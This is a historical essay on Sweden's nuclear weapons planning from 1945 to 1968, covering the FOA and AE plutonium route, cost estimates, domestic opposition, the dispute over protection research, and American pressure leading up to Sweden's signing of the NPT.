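# Sweden's abandoned nuclear weapons program as a case of voluntary technological restraint

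## How close Sweden came to a nuclear weapon

From 1945 to 1968 Sweden prepared to build nuclear weapons but never built any. Its defense scientists worked out how to make a plutonium bomb, a state-controlled company built reactors that might have supplied the plutonium, and military planners settled on an arsenal of about 100 tactical weapons for use against an invading fleet or army. Parliament never voted to make the weapons. In August 1968 the government signed the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) as a state without nuclear arms.

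Sweden is cited as a counterexample to the view, held by some scholars of proliferation, that a country with the technical means will sooner or later try to get the bomb. Its value as a counterexample depends first on whether Sweden really had those means. To find out, the historian Thomas Jonter went through the declassified files on the weapons research for *Sweden and the Bomb* (2001). The Swedish nuclear inspectorate commissioned the work to show international inspectors that the research was over, though the conclusions are Jonter's own.

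### FOA and AE

Sweden belonged to no alliance after the Second World War and faced the Soviet Union across the Baltic. Jonter (2010) writes in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945–1968* that Sweden's military command and much of its political elite came to think nuclear weapons would deter a Soviet attack and strengthen non-alignment. Tage Erlander, the Social Democratic prime minister, wrote in his memoirs that he had favored a Swedish bomb for some years around 1950.

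In April 1945 Sweden merged several military laboratories into the National Defense Research Institute, known by its Swedish initials, FOA. On 17 August, eleven days after Hiroshima, the Supreme Commander's representative on FOA's council asked for an account of what was known about the atomic bomb. The main purpose of FOA's research was protection against such weapons, but from the start it also looked into making one. By the summer of 1946 it had 27 of its own researchers and 27 outside scientists working on the subject.

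In December 1945 Gustaf Ljunggren, who ran FOA's chemistry department, proposed that Sweden build a nuclear power industry and take plutonium for weapons from it as a by-product. The Americans had done the reverse, building a bomb first and getting nuclear energy as a spin-off. Ljunggren's proposal shaped the whole Swedish effort. It seemed economical for a small country with few physicists, but it also tied the bomb to the schedule of the power stations, which ran late.

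In 1947 Sweden set up a nuclear power company, AB Atomenergi (AE). The state took four-sevenths of the shares, and 24 private firms took the rest. In December 1949 FOA and AE signed an agreement under which AE would produce the uranium, make the fuel, design the reactors and separate the plutonium, and FOA would design the weapon.

In a companion report on AE, Jonter found that the partnership was less close than the agreement suggests. Only AE's top managers knew about the weapons work in detail, and most of its engineers cared about electricity and heating. As late as the mid-1950s, neither side knew how much progress the other had made with plutonium. AE separated its first visible speck, 1.5 milligrams, in 1955, but the FOA chemist Jan Rydberg later maintained that FOA had done so in 1954.

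### The route to a plutonium bomb

A nuclear weapon needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and concentrating it takes a large and expensive plant. Sweden judged such a plant beyond its means, and the United States tightly controlled its own nuclear materials in the late 1940s. Plutonium was easier to obtain because any uranium-fueled reactor produces some. Sweden also had large uranium deposits, although in low-grade shale.

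A reactor can run on unenriched uranium if it has the right moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that the chain reaction keeps going. Ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons, but graphite and heavy water, whose hydrogen is the heavier isotope deuterium, both work. FOA began with graphite and by 1953 had changed to heavy water, which needs less uranium. The choice also suited the civilian side, since AE wanted a power industry that did not depend on foreign fuel.

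The plan then ran as follows:

1. AE would extract uranium from the shales of central Sweden. It opened a pilot works at Kvarntorp in 1953, and a larger one at Ranstad began trial runs in 1965.
2. The uranium would go as fuel into a heavy-water reactor, where part of it turns into plutonium-239. Fuel that stays in too long also builds up plutonium-240, which splits of its own accord and can set a weapon off too early, so the operator has to change the fuel often. Weapons-grade plutonium contains little of this isotope. FOA's limit in 1957 was 2%.
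3. A reprocessing plant would separate the plutonium chemically from the used fuel. Rydberg and a colleague, Sten Mogensen, sketched one in 1954 for a huge rock cavern, with the process running along a trench about 150 meters long.
4. FOA would turn the plutonium into metal and build it into a device, with conventional explosives to set it off.
5. Attack aircraft would carry the weapon, at first the Saab A 32 Lansen and later the A 37 Viggen. Planners also considered torpedoes and a ground-based missile.

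Heavy water for a weapons program was difficult to obtain. The United States sold it cheaply, but only for peaceful use and with a right of inspection. A weapons reactor therefore needed what Swedish officials called inspection-free heavy water, which Sweden would have to buy from Norway without conditions or make itself. AE built a pilot plant to make it in Sweden but abandoned the project in 1961.

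### The five studies

On five occasions, FOA worked out what it would take to build a bomb. The figures below come from Jonter's 2001 report, except the 1948 and 1953 figures for plutonium per device, which come from the 2010 article.

| Study | Plutonium per device | Planned output | Cost in kronor | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 36–72 kg | 5–10 devices a year | 450 million | at least 8 years |
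| 1953 | 8–15 kg | 1–3 devices a year, or 3–5 | 240 million plus 26 million a year, or 378 million plus 41 million a year | first reactor by 1960, a second by 1963 |
| 1955 | 6 kg | 3 devices a year, or 5 | 250 million plus 30 million a year, or 350 million plus 45 million a year | 8–10 years, perhaps two fewer |
| 1957 | 6 kg | 40 or 80 kg of plutonium a year | – | 10 kg of weapons-grade plutonium by 1963 |
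| 1965 | – | 100 devices in all | 1,950 million, with carriers, testing and development | 5.5 years from decision to production |

The 1948 estimate was close to guesswork. FOA's physicists had little information beyond what the Americans had published, and they thought a weapon might need 72 kg of plutonium. They therefore imagined a very large graphite reactor making about a kilogram a day. The 450 million kronor did not cover the three or four years of build-up.

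The outlook changed because the estimate of the plutonium needed per weapon fell in seven years to between a sixth and a twelfth of the first figure. The last drop came after an international conference in Geneva in August 1955, where the United States released calculations of critical mass, the smallest amount that will sustain a chain reaction. Until that summer, FOA had assumed that a weapon would need at least 10 kg. Torsten Magnusson, the head of its physics department, now put the figure at 6 kg, in a weapon weighing only about 100 kg. A missile or a torpedo could carry such a weapon, and Magnusson thought a shell fired from a gun could too.

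Sigvard Eklund, AE's head of research, wrote the 1953 study. By April 1954, Magnusson was telling the defense command that a plant for three to five weapons a year needed a first load of 100 to 160 tonnes of uranium, up from the 10 to 40 tonnes estimated the previous May.

Magnusson's 1955 study also settled the choice of material. To produce three weapons a year, the plutonium route would cost 250 million kronor to build and 30 million a year to run. Enriching uranium by gas diffusion, which forces uranium gas through porous barriers, would cost 275 million to build and 60 million a year to run. A third method, electromagnetic separation, would cost 1,200 million to build and 200 million a year to run. The difference in investment between plutonium and gas diffusion is well within the error of such estimates, so the case for plutonium rested on its lower running costs and on the fact, which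 Magnusson stressed, that most of the plant would still be useful for civilian power if Sweden decided against the bomb.

That second argument weakened over time. For the 1957 study ordered by the Supreme Commander, AE recommended in January 1958 a reactor built for weapons alone, because the constant fuel changes would hamper a reactor that also had to produce energy. AE reached the same conclusion in 1960 and 1964. By 1965 the planners had dropped the dual-purpose reactor, and with it much of the saving that Ljunggren had promised.

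The expected date of the first weapon also kept slipping. In July 1958 FOA drew up a program for building a device, which parliament rejected in favor of research on protection. In that program, the date for the first 10 kg of plutonium had moved from 1963 to 1965, and the prototype to 1966. In 1962 a study group preparing the Supreme Commander's next defense plan wrote that delays in the civilian program had pushed the first weapon back to 1972, though ordering heavy water promptly could recover some of the time. Some slippage was inevitable, because these estimates all counted from a decision to build that nobody made. But the estimated time needed to build a bomb hardly shrank either. In 1955 it was eight to ten years, or six to eight at a forced pace, and after another decade of research it was still five and a half.

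### Plutonium for a hundred weapons

At 6 kg each, 100 weapons would have required 600 kg of plutonium. The smaller plan from 1957 would have produced 40 kg a year, enough for between six and seven weapons, so the full arsenal would have taken 15 years. At 80 kg a year, it would have taken seven and a half. The 1962 group estimated that building the arsenal from 1964/65 to 1979/80 would take 2.7% of the defense budget, while building it in 1965–75 would take 5%. For the longer schedule, 40 kg of plutonium a year would have been barely enough, and the shorter one would have required 60 kg a year.

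The estimate of six kilograms per weapon may be too low. In 1961, a working party under the Supreme Commander assumed that two weapons would require a total of 18 to 20 kg. At that rate, an arsenal of 100 weapons would need 900 to 1,000 kg, which would take more than 22 years to produce at the planned 40 kg a year.

Sweden built two heavy-water power reactors that might have contributed to a weapons program. Ågesta, south of Stockholm, started up in 1963 and heated the suburb of Farsta. AE calculated that it could yield 19 kg of plutonium a year, enough for about three weapons. At that rate, a hundred weapons would have taken more than 30 years. The reactor also had no equipment for changing fuel while running, and Jonter calls this capability one of the conditions for making weapons-grade plutonium.

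The Marviken reactor, near Norrköping, was the more serious candidate for producing weapons-grade plutonium. Its designers meant it to refuel while running, and in January 1962 the engineering firm ASEA reported that it could make 125 kg a year. But to guarantee even 70 kg, the operators would have to give up generating electricity. AE and its partners redesigned Marviken several times and ordered enriched uranium for it from Britain and heavy water from the United States, but they abandoned it in 1970 over cost and safety, before it had ever run. By then Swedish industry had switched to light-water reactors.

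Jonter's 2010 article counts both as reactors capable of producing weapons-grade plutonium, which they were on paper. But in the 1960s, FOA had only about 600 grams of plutonium, borrowed from another European country. That was a tenth of the amount needed for one weapon and a thousandth of the amount needed for the arsenal.

### Latent capability

Scholars of proliferation call a state's ability to start a nuclear weapons program its latent capability. Jonter takes the definition from Stephen Meyer's *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation*. Meyer defines a program as an effort to produce at least one nuclear device a year, on average, for several years. A state has latent capability once it can carry out such a program, even if it has not tested a device or prepared an aircraft to deliver one.

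Meyer divides the path to the bomb into four steps. A state decides to acquire latent capability, acquires it, decides to manufacture weapons, and then possesses them. Sweden acquired latent capability but never decided to manufacture weapons. For that reason, Jonter concluded in 2001 that Sweden had not had a nuclear weapons program. By 2010, Jonter accepted that the effort could be called a program, given how much of the plant had already been built.

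Capability also comes in grades, according to how long the first device would take:

- A state with no nuclear infrastructure needs up to six years.
- A state with a modest infrastructure needs two to three.
- A state with an advanced infrastructure needs two at most. It has a reactor that makes plutonium together with a reprocessing plant (or a "hot cell", a shielded chamber for handling radioactive material), or else it has a uranium enrichment plant.

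Meyer dated Sweden's latent capability to 1957, relying on a 1972 dissertation that Jerome Garris wrote from open sources. Jonter, who has seen FOA's files, moves the date to 1955. By the end of that year FOA knew each step of the process and roughly what it would cost. Sweden had a small research reactor in a rock cavern under Stockholm, a pilot uranium works, and chemists who had separated plutonium in the laboratory. Magnusson thought a forced pace might cut two years from the schedule, which Jonter takes to mean a first weapon within six years.

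That reading relies on the low end of the estimate. Subtracting two years from eight to ten leaves six to eight, and Meyer allows six years for a country that starts with nothing. Jonter acknowledges this difficulty but argues that Sweden's engineers, with all forces directed at the goal, would have beaten the estimate and solved the problems that later studies found. That may be so, but the same report also dates Sweden's "sufficient capability to take a decision" on manufacture to 1957, the year Meyer gives. The archive supports a date in the mid-1950s, and the exact year matters little.

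Jonter's report concludes that by 1965 Sweden had an advanced capability and could probably have produced a first device within two years. This goes further than the evidence. Sweden had no enrichment plant and no reprocessing plant. AE had experimental equipment for separating plutonium at its Studsvik site, which might arguably count as Meyer's hot cell, but it was far from able to handle the fuel of a production reactor. In 1960, AE's chief chemist, Erik Haeffner, estimated that a full plant would take nine months to plan and two and a half years to build. The Supreme Commander's working party estimated four years. Both estimates exceed two years, even without the time needed to make a weapon.

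The planners' 1965 estimate of five and a half years is closer to Meyer's lowest grade than to his highest. It was for an orderly peacetime program, and a crash effort would have been faster. "Modest" therefore seems about right, with a first weapon about three years or more after a decision. Jonter's looser description in the 2010 article, a program "capable of producing nuclear weapons within a few years", fits this better.

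### The six-month claim

A much shorter estimate has received more publicity. In 1985 the journalist Christer Larsson began a series in the technical weekly *Ny Teknik* on the history of the Swedish bomb. He claimed that by 1965 everything was in place and Sweden needed only six more months to produce its first weapon if parliament approved. The government appointed an official, Olof Forssberg, to investigate. In 1987 Forssberg rejected Larsson's account on almost every point, but confirmed that FOA had done far-reaching research aimed at making weapons. Jonter, who faults Forssberg on other matters, also finds six months far too short.

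Lack of plutonium alone would have kept Sweden from building a nuclear weapon in 1965. It had no reactor producing weapons-grade material, and that year's plan called for building a new one for the purpose. Sweden also had no way to extract the plutonium from the fuel. In 1962 AE had finished designing a reprocessing plant at Sannäs on the west coast, priced at 116 million kronor and able to produce up to 270 kg of plutonium a year. AE bought land for the plant but never built it.

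Heavy water was also in short supply. Sweden held about 50 tonnes free of inspection and needed another 50 or so, and officials doubted that Norway would supply it all. This was a smaller obstacle that Sweden might have overcome with money and a year or two. In 1965 the chiefs of staff discussed stockpiling heavy water to shorten the wait after a decision to build weapons.

The delivery system was unfinished but would not have delayed the program for long. The 1962 group thought that engineers could easily adapt the Lansen to carry nuclear bombs, though they had not yet done the detailed design work. The group admitted that FOA could not yet describe the physics of the explosion in detail, but it roughly estimated that a weapon would yield 5 to 50 kilotons. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15.

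Larsson's figure is believable only for the final stage, building one crude device from plutonium already available. In 1961 the Supreme Commander's working party thought Swedish scientists knew enough to build a rough first device if they had the material, and Jonter agrees that this was technically possible by 1965. But a device needed at least 6 kg of weapons-grade plutonium. FOA had about 600 grams on loan, and according to Forssberg it was not weapons-grade.

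## Postponing the decision, 1954 to 1961

From February 1956 until it signed the NPT in August 1968, the Swedish government neither ordered nuclear weapons nor formally ruled them out. Officials called this policy freedom of action. Because the government had postponed the decision rather than renounced the weapons, it could keep preparing, and for most of that time FOA went on studying how to make them. Postponement and renunciation are hard to tell apart from outside, because no weapon appears in either case.

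Until 1954 only a small circle of politicians, officers and scientists discussed a Swedish bomb. The head of the air force, Bengt Nordenskiöld, had called for one in 1952, but *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019) dates the serious public debate to a 1954 defense study by the Supreme Commander, Nils Swedlund. Swedlund wanted nuclear weapons mainly for use against an invasion, but also as a deterrent. Svensk Tidskrift, a conservative journal, argued for them in 1959 with the Berlin crisis in mind. It said that Sweden's conventional forces could delay a Soviet occupation but not prevent it, and that the Soviet army had tactical nuclear weapons and trained with them. Maj Britt Theorin, who ran Swedish disarmament policy from 1982 to 1991, recalls in *Ratificera kärnvapenavtalet* (2020) a simpler argument that "our boys" must not have worse weapons than the enemy.

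Swedlund's study put pressure on the parties to take sides. By 1955 the Conservatives wanted nuclear weapons, the Liberals leaned that way without committing themselves, and the Centre Party had no position. Leading members of Erlander's Social Democrats disagreed about the bomb, and the party's pacifist wing opposed any expansion of the armed forces.

### Erlander's two arguments

Erlander wanted his party to reach agreement before he negotiated with the Liberals and Conservatives. The government first discussed the question in November 1955, and the Social Democratic board took it up in February 1956. Erlander had sounded out both camps beforehand, and he came to the meeting with a proposal to put off the decision. He gave two reasons:

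1. The government did not yet know enough about the technical requirements for producing nuclear weapons.
2. The United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating over disarmament. A Swedish decision to build would complicate the talks and probably encourage other countries to do the same.

The first argument was weaker than it sounded, since FOA had finished a study of the production steps and their costs only three months earlier. It would also stop applying once FOA's work advanced. By 1958 that work had gone far enough for parliament to decide, and the government argued instead that Sweden would lose little time by waiting. The government could use the second argument for as long as the talks continued, but it implied that Sweden might build the bomb if they failed.

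Delay helped both camps. Opponents gained time to organize and to work for international disarmament, while supporters gained time for technical preparations. The board agreed to wait until 1958. Supporters gave up very little by waiting, because the reactors that were supposed to supply the plutonium were still years away. Even the Conservatives, when they declared themselves in favor of tactical nuclear weapons in July 1958, did not press for a final decision. The delay is weak evidence of restraint, because it barely set supporters back and Sweden was better prepared each year.

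### Inga Thorsson and the women's federation

The strongest opposition came from Erlander's own party. Inga Thorsson had chaired the Federation of Social Democratic Women since 1952. According to *Inga Margarethe Thorsson*, Gunnel Karlsson's entry in Svenskt kvinnobiografiskt lexikon, she heard about the military's plans from Ulla Lindström, the only woman in the government. At the February board meeting, Thorsson declared that the federation would publicly oppose Swedish nuclear weapons. She and Lindström left the meeting in protest.

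The party leadership had expected the federation to stay silent until the party itself had a position, and critics accused the women of disloyalty. Theorin also remembers how unusual open protest was among Social Democrats. Thorsson's declaration cannot have caused the first postponement, because Erlander had already prepared that proposal. But it did make it harder to approve the weapons later, because Erlander now knew that a decision to build would set a large part of his own movement against him in public. Under Thorsson, the federation grew to more than 70,000 members, the most it had ever had.

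Thorsson entered parliament in 1957, and the next April she answered the government's defense bill with a motion. In *Motioner i Andra kammaren, nr 546 år 1958*, Thorsson (1958) wrote that she and her co-signers could not accept nuclear weapons in the Swedish forces under any circumstances. She cited military, moral and political reasons but explained only the political one. She wrote that international commentators named Sweden, alongside France, as the country closest to producing its own bomb. A Swedish decision could therefore have fateful effects abroad even if it took ten years to carry out, and she considered it most urgent to keep more countries from making nuclear weapons. Erlander had used much the same reasoning to argue for waiting, not for ruling out the bomb permanently as Thorsson did.

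She also rejected the assumption that an immediate decision would have favored the military. She wrote that approval would have required near-unanimity among the public, and that the opposition was strong and seemed to be growing.

Thorsson was still willing to accept a postponement, provided that Sweden's position did not change while it waited. She had no objection to research on the effects of nuclear weapons and on protection against them, but she opposed any research aimed "directly or indirectly" at weapon design, and any preparation for such research. She also opposed buying expensive missiles that could carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. She expected the military to demand the most destructive warhead available once Sweden had paid for the missiles, and feared that the spending would settle a question parliament had left open.

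Thirty-six other members signed the motion, and about half of them were men. Herbert Tingsten, the editor of the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* and a supporter of the bomb, had written that January that supporters formed a majority in every group "apart from women". The sociologist Peterson later argued in *Kvinnofrågor, kvinnomedvetande och klass* (1981) that the usual left-right scale is too narrow for issues that arise in the parts of life where women predominate, and applied the idea to alcohol prohibition and the atomic bomb. Women led the Social Democratic protest, but the signatures suggest that opposition in parliament was broader than Tingsten's remark implied.

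### Undén, AMSA and the polls

Foreign minister Östen Undén opposed the bomb from within the government. Sweden took a seat on the UN Security Council in January 1957 and proposed a moratorium on nuclear tests the same month. In 1961 Undén suggested that the countries without nuclear weapons form a nuclear-free club, but the Western allies did not support the plan. Jonter and Rosengren (2013), in *Swedish Disarmament Policy during the Cold War*, call Sweden's approach before 1968 a "double-track policy". Its diplomats worked for international limits on the spread of nuclear weapons, while its government kept the option of building them in case those efforts failed.

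In 1958, 21 well-known writers, academics and church leaders signed a petition that became the basis of AMSA (its Swedish initials), an action group against a Swedish atomic bomb. The group recruited across much of the political spectrum and sent academics and cultural figures to speak in debates. To keep opponents from discrediting it, AMSA barred communists from speaking at its events or holding prominent positions. This does not seem to have reassured the security services, as SOU's *Den farliga fredsrörelsen* (2002), an official inquiry into the surveillance of peace groups, has a section on AMSA as a perceived threat.

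Labor unions, churches, temperance groups and the Social Democratic youth league also came out against the bomb. In *Så påverkar Sveriges kärnvapenplaner från kalla kriget dagens försvar* (2026), the historian Björn Lundberg describes one of the campaign's arguments, a strategic one: if Sweden meant to use nuclear weapons, it had to expect an enemy to use them against Sweden, perhaps in a preventive strike. The public could read both sides of the debate in Swedish newspapers and magazines, which published nearly 3,000 articles on the subject between 1954 and 1959.

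In 1957, 40% of Swedes supported acquiring nuclear weapons, 36% opposed it and 24% were unsure. By 1965, 17% were in favor, 69% were against and 14% were unsure. The 33-point rise in opposition was matched by a 23-point fall in support and a 10-point fall in the undecided share.

The campaign may well have caused much of this change in opinion, but two polls eight years apart cannot establish that. Voters may have followed their leaders as much as they influenced them, since in the same period the Swedish government took up disarmament as a cause and the military began to lose interest in the bomb. The superpowers also went through the Cuban missile crisis and signed a partial test ban during those years.

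A public majority against the bomb cannot have forced the early delays, because supporters were slightly ahead in 1957. The split in the governing party explains the delays of 1956 and 1958 much better. By 1965, however, any government that chose the bomb would have had to defy more than two-thirds of the public.

### The vote of July 1958

In July 1958, FOA finished planning two research programs so that one would be ready whichever way parliament decided. The device program, for building a weapon, called for 395 staff and about 120 million kronor from 1959 to 1965. The protection program, for defending Sweden against nuclear attack, called for 283 staff and about 100 million kronor.

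Both figures are for research. The device program covered the work needed to design a weapon, including turning plutonium compounds into metal. It did not include a production reactor, a reprocessing plant or aircraft to carry the weapons. Those would have cost far more. In 1962 the cheapest estimate for a complete program of 100 weapons was 1,115 million kronor, more than nine times the device program's budget.

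The protection program was meant to give the armed forces a detailed picture of an attacker's nuclear weapons to help them plan operations, choose tactics and design tanks and fortifications. It too involved producing plutonium, though not of weapons grade. By choosing it, parliament gave up only about a sixth of the money and just over a quarter of the staff that the device program would have had. Some of the overlap between the two programs was unavoidable, because protecting a country against nuclear weapons requires knowing how they work. But it also let Sweden turn down the device program and still learn a good deal about building a bomb.

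The government recommended the protection program and said it was too early for a final decision. The Liberals and the Centre Party agreed, and parliament approved the bill.

In December 1958 Erlander announced a Social Democratic committee to study the question further. He chaired it and appointed members from both camps, with the future prime minister Olof Palme as secretary. Theorin credits protest inside the party with prompting the committee's creation. A year later the committee concluded that Sweden could wait until at least the mid-1960s, by which time international developments should have shown whether the country could be safe without nuclear weapons. Parliament would not need to decide even on design research before 1963.

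Svensk Tidskrift called the result a compromise. The committee had put reducing the risk of war ahead of strengthening the military. The journal found this odd, because it believed that weakness made war more likely, and read it as a concession to the party's advocates of disarmament. The committee also gave supporters of nuclear weapons a concession by holding that postponement would lose no time. Sweden could not have carried out a decision to make the weapons before 1963 in any case.

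### Erlander's change of mind

According to Jonter, Erlander himself began to have doubts in 1957. He had studied some physics at university, and he discussed nuclear matters with his old friend Torsten Gustafson, a physics professor at Lund, and with the Nobel laureates Niels Bohr and Patrick Blackett. In his memoirs he wrote that he needed years of "reading, discussing and thinking" to reach a position that satisfied him. He did not voice opposition to the bomb at the time, even to other leading Social Democrats. In 1961 he told Undén that he now thought nuclear weapons would make Sweden more vulnerable and reduce national and international security.

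The account in Erlander's memoirs may be a little too tidy. They appeared in 1976, when Sweden was well known as an advocate of disarmament, and by then he had good reason to describe his hesitation as a period of careful thought. His diary from the time shows a party leader unsure how to handle a conflict that might split his party, though he was probably also thinking the question through carefully.

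Jonter finds it hard to imagine Sweden reversing course without Erlander's skillful management. He may be right, but knowing the outcome may make Erlander's tactics look more purposeful than they were. The same tactics would have suited a prime minister who planned to approve nuclear weapons in 1963. The change of mind also did not become a decision, as freedom of action remained the official policy and FOA's research continued.

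### The dispute over protection research

How much weapons work FOA did under the heading of protection research is still disputed. In his 1985 articles, Christer Larsson alleged that a small circle of ministers, officers and scientists had deceived the public, parliament and part of the government, and had pushed ahead with weapon design and plutonium production that parliament had forbidden. The 1987 inquiry by Olof Forssberg, who headed the defense ministry's legal secretariat, found that FOA had always kept to the rules and that the government had known about its work.

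The rules themselves changed several times:

- The bill that parliament passed in July 1958 excluded only "research aimed directly at the design of atomic weapons".
- For 1960/61, the government turned down a request from FOA for 5.6 million kronor to prepare a weapon design. It also issued a stricter directive, which banned research aimed at "basic technical and economic information for the manufacture and testing of nuclear weapons".
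- From the 1962/63 fiscal year, this ban no longer appeared in FOA's directives.

Forssberg's case depends on the word "directly". Parliament had not banned every activity whose results might help someone build a bomb, so FOA could study weapon design to understand the weapons' effects. This is a fair reading of the bill, but it relies on the loophole that Thorsson had tried to close in April 1958, when she asked for a ban on research aimed even indirectly at weapon design.

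Jonter agreed in 2001 that Larsson had overstated his case. Parliament had allowed some preparations, and its standing committee on defense could see the secret files, though most members never looked into them. But Jonter also concluded from FOA's archive that the institute had exceeded its limits at least a couple of times. The main example is a study of weapons-grade plutonium that FOA commissioned from AE, which included costs and a location for the plant. Jonter argues that protecting Sweden may have required knowing how a bomb works, but hardly what it would cost to make one in Sweden.

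The timing makes this example less clear-cut. FOA ordered the work in September 1959, months before the stricter directive, when only the vaguer 1958 limit applied. AE delivered one report in April 1960, also before the directive, but it delivered its study of a plutonium factory that summer, as the new rules were coming into force. It is hard to see how a costed plan for such a factory could have complied with them.

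Other work is harder to judge. FOA told the head of the army that a 15-centimeter gun could fire a nuclear shell weighing 40 kg, and it gave Saab the outer dimensions of a 50-kiloton device for a missile study. It was also closely involved in the 1962 study of a complete weapons program. That study formally belonged to the Supreme Commander, who was not bound by FOA's directives. Jonter acknowledges this defense but thinks it makes the official limits look like they were just for show, since the same researchers could do the forbidden work whenever the Supreme Commander asked.

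Jonter's 2019 article goes further and describes protection research as, for practical purposes, a cover for technical preparations. "Cover" is a fair word for the part that dealt with making weapons, but not for all the research. FOA also studied how to clean up radioactive dust and what shock waves do to living organisms, and it worked with the agricultural and veterinary colleges on the ecological effects of radiation. The limits on weapons research also had some effect. The 1962 study complains that "pure design details" could be only partly examined under the existing rules, and it asks for the restrictions to be lifted step by step. Anders Fröman, a former FOA scientist who helped to declassify the files, disagreed with Jonter's analysis of protection research. Jonter thinks it safe to assume that the government knew about the weapons work. If so, Larsson's story of a rogue inner circle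 is less plausible, but the official label is harder to defend.

Forssberg and Jonter also disagree about why the ban disappeared in 1962, only a year after Erlander had told Undén that the bomb would make Sweden less safe. Forssberg suggested that the directive had been stricter than parliament intended. Jonter found little support for this in the 1958 bill. If parliament had already allowed broader research, the Social Democratic committee would have had no reason to ask for it in 1959. Jonter thinks the government wanted the broader research but feared that parliament would refuse, so it quietly stopped putting the limits in writing. This explanation fits the evidence better, although no document records the government's reasons.

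## Why Sweden gave up the option, and how far the choice was its own

In 1966 the Swedish government refused to pay for the preparations that a quick start on the bomb would have needed, and in 1968 it signed the NPT. Whether it gave up the bomb voluntarily depends on what the word means. A state can end up without a weapon for at least four reasons:

- It could have the weapon and has some reason to want it, but decides on its own account that it is better off without it.
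- It would rather spend the money on something else.
- Another state makes the weapon harder to get, or might withhold something valuable in response.
- It expects another state's weapons to protect it.

A state that decides it is better off without the weapon shows restraint in the full sense. A state that finds the weapon too expensive has also made a choice, but it might choose differently if the price fell. A state that relies on a protector has given up owning nuclear weapons but still benefits from them. All four reasons played some part in Sweden's decision.

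### Cost and the armed services

Sweden could probably have afforded nuclear weapons. The Supreme Commander's 1962 study group concluded that the program would fit within the proposed defense budgets without significant cuts to other weapons.

The services do not seem to have shared this confidence. They worried less about whether Sweden could afford a nuclear program than about which of them would lose money to it. According to Jonter's 2019 article, the army and the navy expected the air force to get most of the nuclear money and feared for their own budgets. The air force had doubts too, because it was developing an expensive new fighter and a nuclear program might have meant fewer of the aircraft or none at all.

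Military thinking was also changing. The Kennedy administration was moving away from massive retaliation, the doctrine of using nuclear weapons on a huge scale at the start of a war. Swedish planners came to expect that any use of nuclear weapons would be smaller and depend on the situation.

In 1965 the Supreme Commander, Torsten Rapp, left nuclear weapons out of his proposals for the next defense plan. He called the decision a political matter and asked only for money to continue research. The military had not dropped the idea, though. Jonter's 2001 report describes a meeting that March at which the chiefs of staff found freedom of action too vague to plan around. In May the regional commanders discussed spending 50 million kronor on preparations for a weapons program, including stocks of raw materials. The State Department's intelligence bureau noticed Rapp's repeated efforts to secure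 research funds and Erlander's repeated delays, according to the National Security Archive's *INR’s Nuclear Watch, 1959-1967* (2016), which presents the bureau's reports.

Cost and rivalry therefore explain why the military stopped demanding the weapons, but not why Sweden stopped preparing to make them, because the military still wanted to prepare.

### American uranium and American missiles

At the end of the 1950s the United States lowered the price of enriched uranium. This made light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as the moderator and need enriched fuel, cheaper to run than the heavy-water reactors Sweden was developing for its own natural uranium. But buyers had to agree not to use the American fuel for weapons, and weapons-grade plutonium is harder to get from the used fuel of a light-water reactor. The weapons plan therefore could not use any civilian reactor that switched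 to the cheaper fuel.

The problem soon affected Marviken, the reactor that the 1962 study group had chosen as the best source of plutonium. Participants at a meeting with the chief of the defense staff were told that Marviken would probably start on enriched uranium, mainly for financial reasons, and that the United States would then have the right to inspect it. The operators could have changed to natural uranium later, but that would have caused delays and cost far more, and Sweden could hardly have concealed it.

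Swedish scientists wondered whether the Americans had set the price with this in mind. In January 1963 the FOA chemist Jan Rydberg asked Glenn Seaborg, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission. Seaborg denied any political motive, asked whether Sweden was planning a bomb, and said that the United States took an extremely negative view of the idea. In 2001 Jonter left open whether the low price was a deliberate strategy, but in 2019 he wrote that the United States had cut it to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Jonter may well be right, since Seaborg had reason to deny a political motive whether or not there was one. Even so, the price cut would have been a mild form of pressure, because Sweden remained free to pay more for its own fuel.

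Technical problems, as well as the price, made Marviken unsuitable for weapons. Arms Control Wonk's *The Blue and Yellow Bomb (part 2)* (2009), a post by the arms control specialist Andreas Persbo, reports a design flaw that forced the engineers to use slightly enriched fuel, which AE ordered from Britain. They also had to raise the planned burn-up, the energy drawn from each tonne of fuel, from 5,000 to about 13,000 megawatt-days. This meant the fuel would stay in the reactor too long to yield weapons-grade plutonium.

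American involvement brought American inspectors. They first visited in 1960, and by the mid-1960s they were also inspecting FOA's own laboratory at Ursvik, according to the paper *スウェーデンと原爆* (Jonter 2020, in Japanese).

Sweden also wanted American missiles. In the 1959 fiscal year it ordered 2,000 Sidewinder air-to-air missiles for $10.2 million, and that December it asked about buying or manufacturing several other types. In April 1960 President Eisenhower approved the National Security Council's *Statement of U.S. Policy Toward Scandinavia (Denmark, Norway and Sweden)*, which covered such requests. Under this policy, officials should be prepared to sell Sweden modern weapons or license their manufacture, but they should supply no nuclear warheads and should "discourage Sweden from producing its own nuclear weapons". The paper argued that building a Swedish bomb would be slow and costly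 without outside help, and might divert money from conventional forces that were already useful to the West.

Jonter argues that dependence on these missiles gave the Americans leverage. In the 2020 paper he writes that they let Sweden know, mostly through informal channels, what it could and could not do if it wanted the cooperation to continue. He describes no explicit threat to stop deliveries, but the Swedish government could work out the risk.

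American policy made a Swedish bomb slower and more expensive to build, and it undid the plan to get plutonium cheaply from civilian power stations. A bomb was still possible, since in 1965 the planners had a costed program based on a reactor built only for weapons. Jonter himself accepts that the United States could not, in principle, have stopped Sweden from going ahead.

### The question of an American guarantee

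The same American policy paper contains the nearest thing to a promise of protection. It stated that the United States should "be prepared to come to the assistance of Sweden" as part of a NATO or United Nations response if the Soviet bloc attacked Sweden alone.

The United States made this commitment cautiously. A March 1960 draft included a sentence about coming to Sweden's defense, with NATO countries joining "if possible". The National Security Council deleted that sentence on 1 April and asked the State Department to study the matter. Eisenhower approved the final wording on 10 November, on the understanding that it was a basis for American planning, not for planning within NATO. The commitment did not mention nuclear weapons. President Kennedy rescinded the whole paper in May 1962, less than 18 months after Eisenhower's approval.

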